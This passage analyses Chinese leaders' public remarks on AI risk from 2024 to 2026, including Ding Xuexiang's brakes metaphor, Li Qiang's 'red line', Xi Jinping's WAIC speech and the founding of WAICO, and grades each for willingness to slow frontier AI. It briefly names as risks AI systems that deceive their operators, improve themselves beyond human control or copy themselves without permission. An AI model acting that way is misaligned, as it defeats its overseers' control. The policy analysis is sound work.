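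Ding then says that China will not "blindly follow others' practices or engage in excessive international competition". This is the only sentence in the answer that sounds like a promise about China's own pace, but it depends on what counts as excessive, so it is too vague for anyone to show that China has broken it. Chinese officials use similar language about wasting money. In August 2025 an official at China's economic planning agency promised to avoid "disorderly competition or a 'follow-the-crowd' approach" in AI, out of concern that provinces would duplicate one another's investments, as Fortune (2025) reported. Ding may likewise have meant that China would not match American spending for its own sake. But he was talking about competition between countries, so he may also have been concerned about safety.

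In the next sentence, Ding says that China "has put in place robust regulatory systems, institutions and measures" and is confident that it can manage AI. His choice of tense presents the regulatory work as done.

Ding turns to the rest of the world only after that, and he is less confident about it. He says disorderly competition between countries would become a "gray rhino", a term for a large and visible danger that people ignore. In the ministry's readout, countries might one day "descend into" such competition. In the spoken version, which is sharper, the competition is already under way. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants an international halt to the race towards superhuman AI, quotes it from a C-SPAN video in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). There Ding, presumably through an interpreter, warns against allowing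 "this reckless competition among countries to continue".

The offer at the end also changed. In MIRI's quotation, Ding says "We stand ready" to take part in discussions on "robust rules" under the UN. The official readout has no first-person offer. It says that supporting the UN's central role is important and that the rules should be "strong and effective", which commits China to slightly less than the spoken words.

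Ding cites the UN's experience with "nuclear safety and biosecurity" as the precedent for such rules. This could be the most demanding idea in his answer, depending on which part of that experience he meant. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which belongs to the UN system, sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. A similar agency for AI could verify a pause. For accidents at nuclear power stations, however, governments mostly report on themselves and review each other's reports, and the treaty against biological weapons has no inspectors. The English translations don't settle which he meant. Geopolitechs has "nuclear and biological security", which sounds more like weapons, while the ministry's "nuclear safety" sounds more like reactors. Both presumably translate the same Chinese word, *anquan*.

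Some Chinese scholars doubt that the nuclear model fits AI. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University argue in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (2025), an article on the "trap" of nuclear analogies, that such comparisons overlook how differently the two technologies work and spread their effects. They add that a Cold War frame reduces the problem to two superpowers and ignores everyone else. The Non-Proliferation Treaty would also be an awkward model for China because it allowed five countries to keep nuclear weapons and asked the rest to forgo them, whereas China wants every country to have an equal right to develop AI.

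### Two readings of the image

The cautious reading treats brakes as a condition on speed:

1. Safeguards are to AI what brakes are to a car.
2. A driver who doubts the brakes should not speed up.
3. Nobody can yet be sure that the safeguards on frontier AI work.
4. So nobody should speed up the development of frontier AI.

The confident reading treats brakes as the thing that makes speed possible:

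1. Safeguards are to AI what brakes are to a car.
2. A driver who trusts the brakes can speed up.
3. China can trust its safeguards.
4. So China can speed up.

On the second premise, the cautious reading is closer to Ding's words. He said that drivers without trustworthy brakes will not feel safe accelerating. It doesn't strictly follow that drivers with good brakes can accelerate, since there may be fog or a queue ahead. But listeners usually infer that they can, just as someone told they can't enter without a ticket expects to get in with one.

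The third premise favours the confident reading, because Ding himself says that China has robust regulation and is confident that it works. The cautious reading needs a different third premise, which Ding does not state and, in China's case, contradicts. The aims he lists for AI also support moving quickly, since all of them depend on more and better AI.

The last part of the answer fits the cautious reading better. If the world still needs to write strong rules, it has no brakes yet, and China's domestic regulation cannot stop a dangerous model trained in another country. Applying the driver's rule to all countries would give each of them a reason not to accelerate until the rules exist. Ding comes close to this argument when he warns about the gray rhino, but he goes straight from the danger of competition to the role of the UN, without suggesting that anyone develop AI more slowly in the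 meantime.

The confident reading fits what Ding says about China, and the cautious one fits a conclusion about the world that he didn't draw. The two readings would lead to different policies if China's leaders came to doubt their own safeguards. Ding didn't say what the brakes are supposed to stop, and a rule that keeps a chatbot from producing banned content may do nothing to stop a model from deceiving its operators. A leader who admitted this could cite Ding's sentence as a reason to slow down, and foreign negotiators could quote it back to Beijing, although it wouldn't bind anyone.

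Ding's answer is at level 2 on the scale of restraint, since he names AI as a source of risk and points to regulation at home. His call for UN rules does not raise the grade, because he mentions no use of AI that the rules should forbid. The answer would have reached level 4 if he had said that no country should train more powerful models until the rules were ready. The prepared address does not reach level 1. It was also a non-binding statement to foreign investors, whom Ding had good reason to reassure.

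### How others used the line

Ding's brakes metaphor attracted little attention at first. The South China Morning Post's live blog, by Bela, Chen and colleagues, had the headline *Ding warns Davos AI can be 'Ali Baba's cave' or Pandora's box*, and Cao opened with the same two images. The Chinese business magazine Caixin led with the promise to foreign investors in *China Will Treat Foreign and Domestic Firms Equally, Vice Premier Tells Davos* (2025). Xinhua's English report on the AI answer, *Chinese vice premier urges tech innovations for global benefit* (2025), kept the references to robust regulation and the gray rhino but left out the brakes, the sentence on excessive competition and the nuclear precedent. Xinhua may have been short of space, but its editors would probably not have cut the brakes if they had thought the metaphor was a new policy.

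Analysts at Trivium China, a research firm that follows Chinese policy, did not find much new in the speech either, and titled their note *Ding Xuexiang reiterates China's AI positions at Davos* (2025). They thought the speech's unspoken message was that China's AI policy differs from America's. The contrast was easy to draw because Trump had revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety the day before Ding spoke.

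Tse relied more on the sentence, using it to argue against Americans who say that China ignores safety and that the United States therefore can't risk regulating. He replied that "true speed requires control" and that Chinese leaders see safety as "a prerequisite", not a constraint. This confident reading suits his purpose, because an American who fears losing the race is more likely to accept brakes that help the car go faster. His argument requires only that Chinese leaders care about safety, not that they be willing to slow down.

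MIRI has more reason to look for such willingness, yet its memo omits Ding's remark about brakes and quotes only his "gray rhino" warning and his offer to discuss rules. The April 2026 edition listed Ding first among promising statements, but by July Xi had replaced him at the top. The quotation supports MIRI's claim that China wants to engage on global AI governance. But MIRI leaves out Ding's confidence in China's existing regulation, which readers need to know about to judge how much more China thinks it has to do.

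In September 2026, after several American AI executives had called for slower development of frontier AI, China Daily published the columnist Zhou Shuchun's *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes*. Zhou conceded that fears of AI outpacing human control were "not entirely unfounded" but argued for different priorities. Zhou may not have been thinking of Ding, but a state newspaper would probably not have printed that headline if its editors had understood Ding's remark about brakes as a promise to slow down.

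## Premier Li Qiang at Davos and the World AI Conference, 2024 and 2025

Premier Li Qiang left AI risk out of his prepared speech at Davos in January 2024 but raised it when taking questions, as Ding did the following year. Li also opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024 and July 2025. Because the speaker and most of the themes stayed the same, his remarks on these three occasions are a fair test of whether the Chinese leadership's warnings to foreigners were getting stronger.

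| Occasion | Dangers named | Limit proposed | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davos, January 2024, prepared address | None from AI | None | – |
| Davos, January 2024, answer to a question | Risks to security and ethics | Human control; an undefined "red line" | 2 |
| WAIC, July 2024 | Challenges in law, security, employment and ethics | None | 1 |
| WAIC, July 2025 | Machine hallucination, deepfakes, AI proliferation | Human control; global rules with no stated content | 2 |

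### The red line at Davos

On 16 January 2024 AFP reported, in *China premier says 'red line' needed in AI development* (2024), that Li had said "in a speech" that AI development needed "a red line that must not be crossed". Neither the official text of the speech, *Davos 2024* (Li, 2024), nor the Chinese version, *李强在世界经济论坛2024年年会开幕式上的特别致辞* (Li, 2024), mentions a red line. The official text mentions AI once, between big data and blockchain in a list of technologies that are spreading quickly in China. Speaking about technology more generally, Li said it should not become "a means to restrict or contain the development of other countries".

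Li raised the red line afterwards, in a long answer about China's role in global AI governance. He called AI a "double-edged sword" that brings risks to security and ethics, according to *From Sam Altman to António Guterres* (Whiting, 2024), a collection of Davos quotations. He did not define the line, and reports of his answer suggest two different ideas of what it should exclude.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #9* connects the red line that everyone must observe in development with the principle that humans must control machines. On this reading, the line rules out machines that control people. But in AFP's quotation, Li bases the line on the idea that AI should serve human progress ("So there should be a red line"), then says that AI must not benefit "only a small group of people". A line drawn on that basis could exclude almost any use of AI that Beijing considers unfair, including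 an American monopoly.

Scientists who call for red lines usually want them tied to behaviour that can be tested for, such as a model copying itself without permission. Li accepted that AI development has to remain within limits but didn't say what they were, so his answer stays at level 2. It would have reached level 3 if he had named one such behaviour and offered to prohibit it by agreement. He also mentioned Shanghai's expert committees on AI strategy and ethics, but Concordia AI found nothing new in this. Shanghai had set up both by 2022, and Li ran the city from 2017 to 2022.

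The official record of Li's answer is weaker than the answer itself. The readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) says that AI needs "good governance" and should contribute to human progress, but it omits both the red line and human control of machines. Caixin reported both, so Beijing was not hiding them, but a foreign diplomat who wanted to hold China to the red line could not cite the ministry's readout.

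### WAIC 2024

Li's speech in Shanghai on 4 July 2024 was mostly about making AI available to more people. The official readout, *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024), describes problems in one sentence, where AI "faces a series of new challenges" in law, security, employment and ethics. That sentence takes up 22 of the roughly 450 words on the speech. It presents the challenges as obstacles for AI and does not mention anyone whom AI might harm.

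Li then made three proposals:

1. Countries should do joint research, let data cross borders, trade equipment freely and keep supply chains stable.
2. They should help developing countries get networks, computing power and data, and offer cheap AI services to small businesses and the public.
3. They should coordinate their rules and technical standards, and set up an international mechanism open to all, so that AI is "safe, reliable, and controllable".

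The first two would help AI improve and spread faster. The third could slow it down if the common rules included limits, but Li did not suggest any. In China Daily's *China urges consensus on global AI governance* (2024), only Sassine Ghazi, chief executive of the American chip-design company Synopsys, talks about the pace of innovation. He said companies had to balance it with responsibility.

The Shanghai speech was weaker than the Davos answer and only reaches level 1. Li did not repeat the red line, and he referred to human control only through the stock word "controllable". The setting explains some of the difference, since Li was answering a question about governance at Davos but hosting an industry event in Shanghai. The UN General Assembly had also adopted China's resolution on AI capacity-building three days earlier, which gave him a diplomatic success to promote.

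### WAIC 2025, from the risks to the remedies

Li returned to WAIC on 26 July 2025. The government never published his full remarks. The fullest text is an official summary, which Geopolitechs (2025) translated into English. News reports include some phrases that the summary leaves out.

Li began with Xi's view that AI was close to explosive growth, and described rapid progress in language models and robots. He then turned to the risks, citing "machine hallucinations, deep fakes and AI proliferation", according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). A model hallucinates when it presents something false as fact, and a deepfake is a realistic but fabricated image, video or recording.

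"Proliferation" is harder to interpret. In arms control it means the spread of weapons to new owners, and some AI safety researchers worry about dangerous models spreading in this way. But Li spent much of the speech offering to share AI with more countries, so he may have meant a flood of AI-generated content or low-quality products. Bloomberg Tax's *China Premier Warns of AI 'Monopoly' as US Effort Quickens* (2025) also lists job losses and economic upheaval among the risks.

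Li then said, in a line that many foreign readers would see first, that how to balance development and security "urgently requires further consensus from the entire society" (AFP's translation). He didn't say whether the current balance was too cautious or too reckless, so a minister who wanted fewer safety rules could have said the same thing. Li was firmer when he went on to say that AI must remain a tool that humans control, as Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025) reported.

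His three proposals were again about innovation, access and governance, but access now came first. Each seems to have answered a particular complaint:

| Proposal | Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide access | AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies | Share Chinese experience and products, especially with poorer countries |
| Joint innovation | Too few AI chips; restrictions on the exchange of talent | Joint research; more open-source AI |
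| Joint governance | Countries' rules are fragmented | A global framework with broad support, as soon as possible |

Reuters' *China proposes new global AI cooperation organisation* (2025) reports the "exclusive game" warning and interprets it as a reference to American efforts to hold back Chinese AI. An AFP report in the Taipei Times (2025) quotes Li giving the cause as "technological monopolies, controls and blockage", a sharper version of his Davos complaint about using technology to contain other countries. The official summary omits the "exclusive game" warning, the chip shortage and the three examples of risk. Its editors therefore seem to have cut specifics of every kind, and there is no sign that they were trying to play down the dangers in particular.

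The three problems either leave some countries with too little AI or make it hard for governments to work together, and none is a danger from AI itself. The remedies therefore concern access and coordination, and two of them would speed up development. More open-source AI would also make a later halt harder to enforce, because a company cannot take back copies of a model once people have downloaded them.

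Li's examples of risk are not reasons to slow AI development either. Governments can require labels on deepfakes without limiting model capabilities. Developers often reduce hallucination by building better models, so that risk might even be a reason to go faster. In the published accounts of his speech, Li does not mention the dangers that could justify a slowdown: AI systems that deceive their operators or improve themselves beyond human control, and AI that helps people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

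Other speakers at the same conference did discuss these dangers. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned that self-improving AI could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Yu Xiaohui, the head of a government think tank, raised the possible misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, compared developing AI to raising a tiger cub. The organisers were clearly willing to have such dangers discussed on stage.

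The day before Li's 2025 speech, Hinton and other Chinese and Western scientists had released the Shanghai Consensus, which called for global red lines that countries could verify. This was a more precise version of what Li had asked for at Davos eighteen months earlier. The published accounts of his 2025 speech don't mention red lines. Concordia AI's staff, who were in the hall, wrote that Li's full remarks covered some topics in more depth than the government's summary, so he may have said more about risk than the government published.

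### The offer of a world AI organisation

Li's main proposal in the speech was a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), provisionally headquartered in Shanghai. A year earlier he had asked for an international mechanism open to all countries, and now China was offering to host one. Official media listed its goals as deeper cooperation on innovation, inclusive development and coordinated governance, which repeat the headings of Li's 2024 proposals almost word for word.

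Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu described the organisation to reporters as a response to developing countries' demand for access to AI. Cao (2025) reported in *Nation helps to boost AI development, governance* that he expected it to help countries "fully unleash the unlimited potential of AI". His description suggests that the organisation was probably not intended to restrain frontier AI.

China's offer to found an organisation required more of it than a speech, because a founding government has to fund the organisation and persuade others to join. The offer is evidence that China wants to spread AI and lead an institution, but a government unwilling to slow down would have as much reason to make it as one prepared to do so. Concordia AI found that the plans lacked a timetable and were too vague to judge. However, Ma invited other countries to help with the initial design, which gave them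 a chance to ask for safety functions such as shared testing. The conference's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published the same day, contained more detail on safety than Li's summary.

### The American plan and the headlines

Three days before the speech, on 23 July, the Trump administration published its own AI plan. Trump promised to "remove red tape and onerous regulation" that could hold back American companies. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, pointed out to AFP that this contrasted with Li's call for global rules. The American plan also aimed to sell more AI to allies, so it and Li's offer to share Chinese products competed for foreign customers.

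Li probably didn't write the speech as a reply to Trump, however. Concordia AI judged the speech's main messages "very similar" to those of July 2024, when Joe Biden was still president. The American plan made a familiar Chinese position look more distinctive than it had a year earlier.

News organisations opened their reports very differently. AFP put the risk passage first in *China says balance between AI development, security 'urgently requires consensus'* (2025), and the Taipei Times did the same with AFP's longer report. Reuters led with the new organisation, while Bloomberg Tax put the monopoly warning in its headline. Xinhua began with the governance framework and covered the risks later.

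In Geopolitechs' translation of the official summary, the sentence on risk takes up 27 of about 390 words, or 7 per cent. Adding China Daily's three examples would raise the share to about 9 per cent. Even counting the sentence about human control as well, only about a seventh of the text concerns danger. On the narrowest count, the share rose from 5 per cent in 2024 to 7 per cent, but the editing or translation of the summaries could easily explain so small a difference.

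AFP had good reason to quote Li's sentence about balance, since a premier was calling the matter urgent, but its report made the sentence stronger. Its opening line says Li warned that AI development "must be weighed against the security risks", which sounds like a willingness to give up some development. In the quotation, he says only that people need to agree on a balance. *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation* (Sobhan, 2025), from the German broadcaster DW, combines two separate points. It reports Li warning that AI could become an exclusive game without a global consensus, whereas in AFP's quotation the cause is monopolies and controls. A reader of either report could think that Li had asked for tighter limits on AI, when he had mostly asked for wider access to it.

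### Stronger warnings, vaguer limits

The 2025 speech is at level 2, one step above the 2024 speech, because Li said explicitly that humans must control AI and asked for global rules soon. His examples of risk were also more concrete. But his strongest statement about a limit was still the red line he mentioned in January 2024, which he did not define and did not repeat in the published version of either Shanghai speech.

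Li gave his gravest warning later, on 24 June 2026, at the World Economic Forum's summer meeting in Dalian, China. According to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid losing control*, he spoke of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology" and of serious consequences if governance failed to keep up. He was talking about technology in general, with AI as an example. Xi spoke at WAIC a month later, so Li may have been using language the leadership had already agreed on.

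In his Dalian warning about pace, Li asked governments to make rules faster. Governments could also close the gap between rules and technology by slowing the technology down, but Li is not reported to have suggested this, so the warning by itself is only level 1. In the same speech he praised the "explosive growth" of China's AI sector, as RTHK reported in *Innovation key to China's long-term prospects* (2026). The Associated Press instead led *Premier says China's tech advancements an 'opportunity' for the world* (Chan, 2026) with Li's wish that foreigners stop seeing Chinese technology as a threat.

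## Xi Jinping at the World AI Conference in July 2026

Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, as Li Qiang had done in the two previous years. Xi had never attended in person before, according to *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026), a report for the German broadcaster DW. His speech carries more authority than any other Chinese statement to foreigners about AI risk. Xi outranks every other speaker, and he was reading a prepared address, whereas Ding's remark about brakes and Li's about a red line were answers to questions. The government also published the whole speech in Chinese and English, so readers don't have to rely on an official summary. Only the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, which Xi also announced, has nearly as much authority.

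### Four questions and four observations

Xi began with the Dartmouth workshop, where young scholars had proposed the idea of artificial intelligence seventy years earlier. He compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, then asked four questions. *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance System* (2026), a translation by the newsletter Sinocism, gives the first as "when machines begin to think, how are humans to get along with them?" The others were about safety when algorithms take part in decisions, governance when technology challenges ethics, and fairness when the gap between countries keeps widening.

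The question about thinking machines assumes that somebody will build them. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati connects the question to a vision Chinese leaders have developed over a decade, in which people work alongside machine intelligence and robots help the economy grow.

In the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), Xi then makes four "observations":

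1. Countries should seize a "rare, historic opportunity" to share AI, encourage open source and build new industries.
2. They should be more aware of the risks and keep AI "secure and controllable".
3. AI should not erode the diversity of the world's cultures.
4. Countries should coordinate their rules and standards, agree on a global framework soon, and help developing countries so that AI does not create "new historical injustice".

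In the observation on culture, Xi says that people must "shape the values of AI with humanity's common values". The sentences around this line are about tolerance between civilizations, and "humanity's common values" is a stock phrase of Xi's diplomacy. He is therefore probably not referring to alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, though AI researchers abroad could read the line that way.

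The order of the list is more informative. Xi gave risk its own heading and put it ahead of global governance, whereas Li had left safe and controllable AI to the last of three proposals in both of his Shanghai speeches. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group also noticed the change, writing that safety used to sit at the bottom of leaders' remarks or get a "dutiful nod" among other governance topics.

### The paragraph on risk

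Xi asked countries to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI but gave no example of either. The host's summary of the conference, published in English as Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), partly clarifies these terms. In a passage on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user, it calls for better "endogenous security capacity" and for action on risks "derived from their application". The Chinese version of the summary uses the same two words as Xi, *neisheng* (arising from within) and *yansheng* (derived).

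On that usage, an agent that disregards its instructions would be an inherent risk, and a criminal who uses a working agent for fraud would be a secondary one. Inherent risks would include both a model that deceives its operators and one with an ordinary software flaw. Arcesati therefore treats the distinction only as a hint that Xi might be worried about safety flaws in the design of models.

Xi proposed laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Apart from the laws, governments prepare for floods and epidemics in the same way. For AI, these measures might mean detecting a dangerous capability in a new model, alerting other developers and taking the model offline. Such a system could also support a slowdown if governments agreed in advance to stop further training after a certain warning, but Xi didn't propose this.

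Xi's speech was in some ways less specific than his 2023 Initiative. It does not mention testing that varies with the level of risk or traceable AI systems, both of which the Initiative called for. The aim of keeping AI "always under human control" comes almost word for word from the Initiative. The main additions are the two kinds of risk and the preparations for an emergency.

In the last sentence of the paragraph, Xi called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" and putting one country's security above that of others. In the Associated Press report *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, Ng and Chan (2026) call this a longstanding Chinese complaint and mention it alongside American-led restrictions on technology exports. Xi used the word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", five times in the paragraph, twice about AI and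 three times about the security of nations, so the Chinese wording makes it easy to move from the dangers of AI to the behaviour of the United States.

Chinese diplomats could quote this sentence in negotiations if Washington asked China to hold back frontier AI for the sake of American security. It would be harder to use against a proposal that put the same limits on both countries.

### The horse and its speed

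Xi said China is improving its laws and ethical principles so that "this fine steed of AI gallops with both speed and stability". The Chinese word for the steed is *qianlima*, a legendary horse that can run a thousand *li*, about 500 kilometres, in a day. Ding had compared AI to a car, and Zhang Jun had compared it to a wild, runaway horse at the Security Council in 2023.

In Ding's metaphor, a driver has to trust the brakes before speeding up, so a driver who doubts them has a reason to hold back. Xi wants the horse to be both fast and steady, and does not suggest that one might have to come at the expense of the other. Advocates of a slowdown can therefore find less support in Xi's metaphor than in Ding's.

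The horse image appears again near the end of the speech, but only in Chinese. Xi used an idiom that means "a thousand *li* in a day", which the official English translates as AI "advancing at a staggering speed". A bilingual edition from Yunnan province's foreign affairs office prints the two versions side by side. They differ in several other places that affect what Xi seems to be promising.

| Chinese, translated literally | Official English | Effect of the change |
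|---|---|---|
| China "gives equal weight to development and security" | China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development" | A balance becomes an emphasis on safety |
| The faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve measures against loss of control | People must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" | Safeguards no longer have to keep up with speed |
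| The faster AI advances, the more precisely people must judge the degree of regulation | Oversight must be "precise and effective" | The hint that rules can be too strict disappears |
| "Safe, reliable, controllable" | "Safe, secure and controllable" | Reliability drops out, and *anquan* appears twice |
| Give real effect to the UN's important role | "Recognize the important role of the United Nations" | The English asks for less |

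The change to "equal weight" is the most misleading. The English version of the 2023 Initiative had "equal emphasis", so someone who compared only the English texts would think China had moved towards safety, even though Xi was still describing a balance in Chinese.

Xi's sentence about loss of control is stronger in Chinese. It uses a pattern meaning "the more this, the more that" to say that faster progress in AI requires faster work on safeguards. This is the closest he came to discussing pace, but he treated the speed of AI as given and the safeguards as the thing to adjust. If safeguards could not keep up, a cautious government might conclude that AI development should slow down. Xi did not say so, but his sentence does not rule it out.

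The Foreign Ministry's readout, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), and the Chinese readout carried by the overseas edition of People's Daily on 18 July both leave out the references to the horse and to loss of control, so many readers would have missed them. The same issue of People's Daily printed the full speech, so the editors were not hiding anything. They may have cut the closing remarks for length. But they kept the inherent and secondary risks, the early warning and the human control, which suggests that they did not consider "loss of control" the main news.

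### How much of the speech is about danger

The official English text has about 1,350 words, excluding its title and greetings. The table shows the number of words on each subject, rounded to the nearest five, with each hyphenated term counted as one word.

| Subject | Passages | Words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk and regulation | Observation on risk, without the sentence on national security; paragraph with the steed; sentence on loss of control | 160 | 12% |
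| Development | Observation on innovation; paragraph on China's Five-Year Plan and AI industry | 215 | 16% |
| Cooperation | Observation on global governance; China's past contributions; WAICO; new pledges | 375 | 28% |
| Other | Opening, questions, culture, national security, rest of the closing | 600 | 44% |

Some passages could be classified differently. Moving the opening questions about thinking machines, security and ethics into the first row would raise its share to 14 per cent. The cooperation row also includes a good deal about development, since most of what China offers other countries is help with using AI.

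By a similar count, about a seventh of the official summary of Li's 2025 speech concerned danger. Xi therefore doesn't seem to have spent a larger share of his speech on the subject than Li did. The shift Lu describes is in the prominence and detail of the warnings.

### What Xi may have meant by loss of control

Xi had already warned the Politburo about loss of control in January 2026, but he was discussing future technologies in general. In Shanghai he applied the term to AI specifically. Arcesati thinks he probably meant "the risk of AI systems running afoul". She doubts he meant alignment risk as researchers abroad understand it, which in the worst case means a very capable system that threatens all of humanity. An essay published the day before the speech in the party's leading theory journal seemed to her to lean towards a wider idea of control that includes preserving human judgement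 and power.

Arcesati considers it important to watch whether the speech leads to more technical safety research or to tighter regulation of the industry. More research would be better evidence that Xi was worried about AI itself. Tighter regulation could also address that worry, but it would suit a government that mainly wanted control over companies and content.

Lu's explanation is that when Chinese models lagged behind, officials saw the safety of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind many AI products, as a distant concern and thought it enough to regulate applications. Now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, the leadership sounds more concerned. Xi had also spent more time than usual on AI safety at a national science and technology conference a few days earlier. Lu calls all this a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" and leaves open whether it is strategic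 or opportunistic.

The timing can't settle that question. A country with models near the frontier has more dangerous systems to worry about and more foreign customers to reassure, and either would make its leaders talk about safety more. Lu points out that China still places only modest requirements on foundation models. She also thinks the speech could give American and Chinese officials an opening to discuss safety in their new dialogue on AI.

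Kendra Schaefer, who leads research on technology policy at Trivium China, expects Chinese regulation to bring more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies can release. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who was at the conference, describes the officials' speeches there as policy guidance for companies to interpret. On regulation, then, Xi's speech was more than empty talk for foreigners, because he was also telling the people who work under him what he wants.

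Schaefer was struck that Xi still supported open source. Observers had begun to wonder how long Chinese companies could keep giving their best models away, since training costs are rising and more powerful models are more dangerous if misused. Arcesati mentions media reports that China might restrict foreign access to some of its open models, but it was unclear whether officials were worried about safety or losing know-how. For the moment Xi wanted both openness and an emergency response system, which are hard to combine because nobody can take back a downloaded copy of an open model. The Chinese company Moonshot released one such model, Kimi K3, during the conference.

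### Level 2, and silence on pace

The speech is at level 2 on the scale of restraint. Xi named loss of control and misuse as dangers and called for domestic laws and systems to deal with them, more clearly and with more authority than any earlier speaker. The speech does not reach level 3 because Xi offered no agreement to give up a particular use of AI. He called for a global framework "at an early date", but said only that it should rest on consensus and coordinate countries' strategies, rules and standards.

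Xi said nothing about slowing AI development. The Chair's Statement comes slightly closer. In a passage about cyberattacks on banks, power grids, telecommunications and transport, it asks the world's leading AI companies to "advance R&D with prudence" and to fit their models with guardrails. A company could do both without delaying anything. Zhang Jun went further in 2023, when he asked leading companies to avoid developing some risky technologies at all.

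A summit of governments would have been an awkward place to propose a slowdown, since many of the guests had come to get more AI. The Chair's Statement begins its recommendations with innovation and the spread of AI through industries and households. News reports also focused on access and rivalry. Ng and Chan do not mention loss of control or human control, and the South China Morning Post put the Global South's grievance in the headline of *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era* (Ma, 2026).

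Chinese scholars who wrote about the speech chose similar themes. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University argued in the magazine Beijing Review that AI should not become a tool of competition and monopoly for a few countries, and called for balance between development and security. In August, People's Daily published *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods*, an article by two other academics, Xue and Chen (2026).

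### The founding of WAICO

The day before the speech, Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Li had proposed a year earlier. Representatives of 29 countries took part in the signing, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The agreement describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Its purpose is to promote cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

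Vaid reported that the founders included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, as well as 12 Asian and 10 African countries. The United States and EU members were absent. Eight more countries signed at the end of July, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, according to the state broadcaster CCTV.

WAICO operates outside the UN system, as Caixin Global (2026) noted, although Chinese envoys had spent three years asking for AI governance centred on the UN. In his speech Xi gave the UN an "important" role, whereas Zhang Jun and Ding had said "central". The difference may not mean much, since the Chair's Statement kept "central". UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

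A world AI organisation could in principle set limits or inspect data centres, but China has described a different sort of body. Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), a report on its plans, lists three priorities:

- helping countries build up their ability to use AI, through training, joint research and exchanges of technology and policy
- matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and encouraging shared open-source projects
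- supporting the UN and a fairer system of global governance

According to the report, membership will also not bring "unnecessary constraints and restrictions" on a country's AI development. The word "unnecessary" allows for some limits, but a government that wanted an organisation to restrain frontier AI would be unlikely to recruit members with this promise. The Chair's Statement says that WAICO will support the Global South in "accelerating AI development".

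Xi's own pledges were also about access. Over five years, China will offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, or only about 1,000 a year for the entire developing world. It will set up centres for applying AI with six international groupings, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. It will also help 30 countries use MAZU, a Chinese system that uses AI to warn of dangerous weather. These promises have numbers and a deadline, so other governments can check whether China keeps them, which they cannot do with anything Xi said about controlling AI.

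Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, thinks developing countries were the intended audience for the whole event. She writes that Xi's lines about respecting other cultures were not meant for policymakers in Washington, who might dismiss them. She thinks China's offers to protect developing countries from being shut out of the AI economy probably carry more weight in countries without frontier AI companies, which is most of the world. She doubts China will always keep its promises of diversity and equality. Taiwan, for example, is building a language model on its own government data and minority languages, and she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that.

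George Chen of The Asia Group told the Associated Press that WAICO could be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led framework for AI supply chains whose members include Japan, Britain and India. Schaefer also sees it as a way to compete with the United States, by drawing developing countries towards Chinese AI. She notes that China's earlier attempts to found organisations for governing technology have not been very successful, and she wants to see a broader range of countries join before she believes this one is gaining traction.

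China's legislature approved the founding agreement on 6 November 2026, Beijing Daily reported, making China the first country to ratify it. WAICO had 38 founding members by then but was still being set up. When asked about the decision, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the work would focus on practical cooperation and training for the Global South, so that all countries could share in the "opportunities and dividends" of AI, according to Xinhua.

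## The Foreign Ministry's answers to calls for an AI slowdown, September to December 2026

Xi did not mention slowing AI development in his July speech. Two months later, several American AI executives called for a slowdown, and foreign reporters began asking the Chinese Foreign Ministry about it. Their questions are the most direct test of China's position so far, although a spokesperson's reply ranks lowest among official remarks.

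| Date (2026) | Asked by | Subject of the question | Answer | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September | Reuters | Calls for a slowdown; claim that a Chinese lead would endanger the US | Objects to "fear-mongering" | None |
| 15 September | Bloomberg | Calls for a slowdown; biological weapons | Safeguards, rules at home, global governance | 2 |
| 22 September | Sky News | American motives; plans for the summit with Trump | China's position is already clear | None |
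| 8 December | Bloomberg | Would China agree to slow down? | Safeguards, talks at the UN | 2 |

### Amodei's essay

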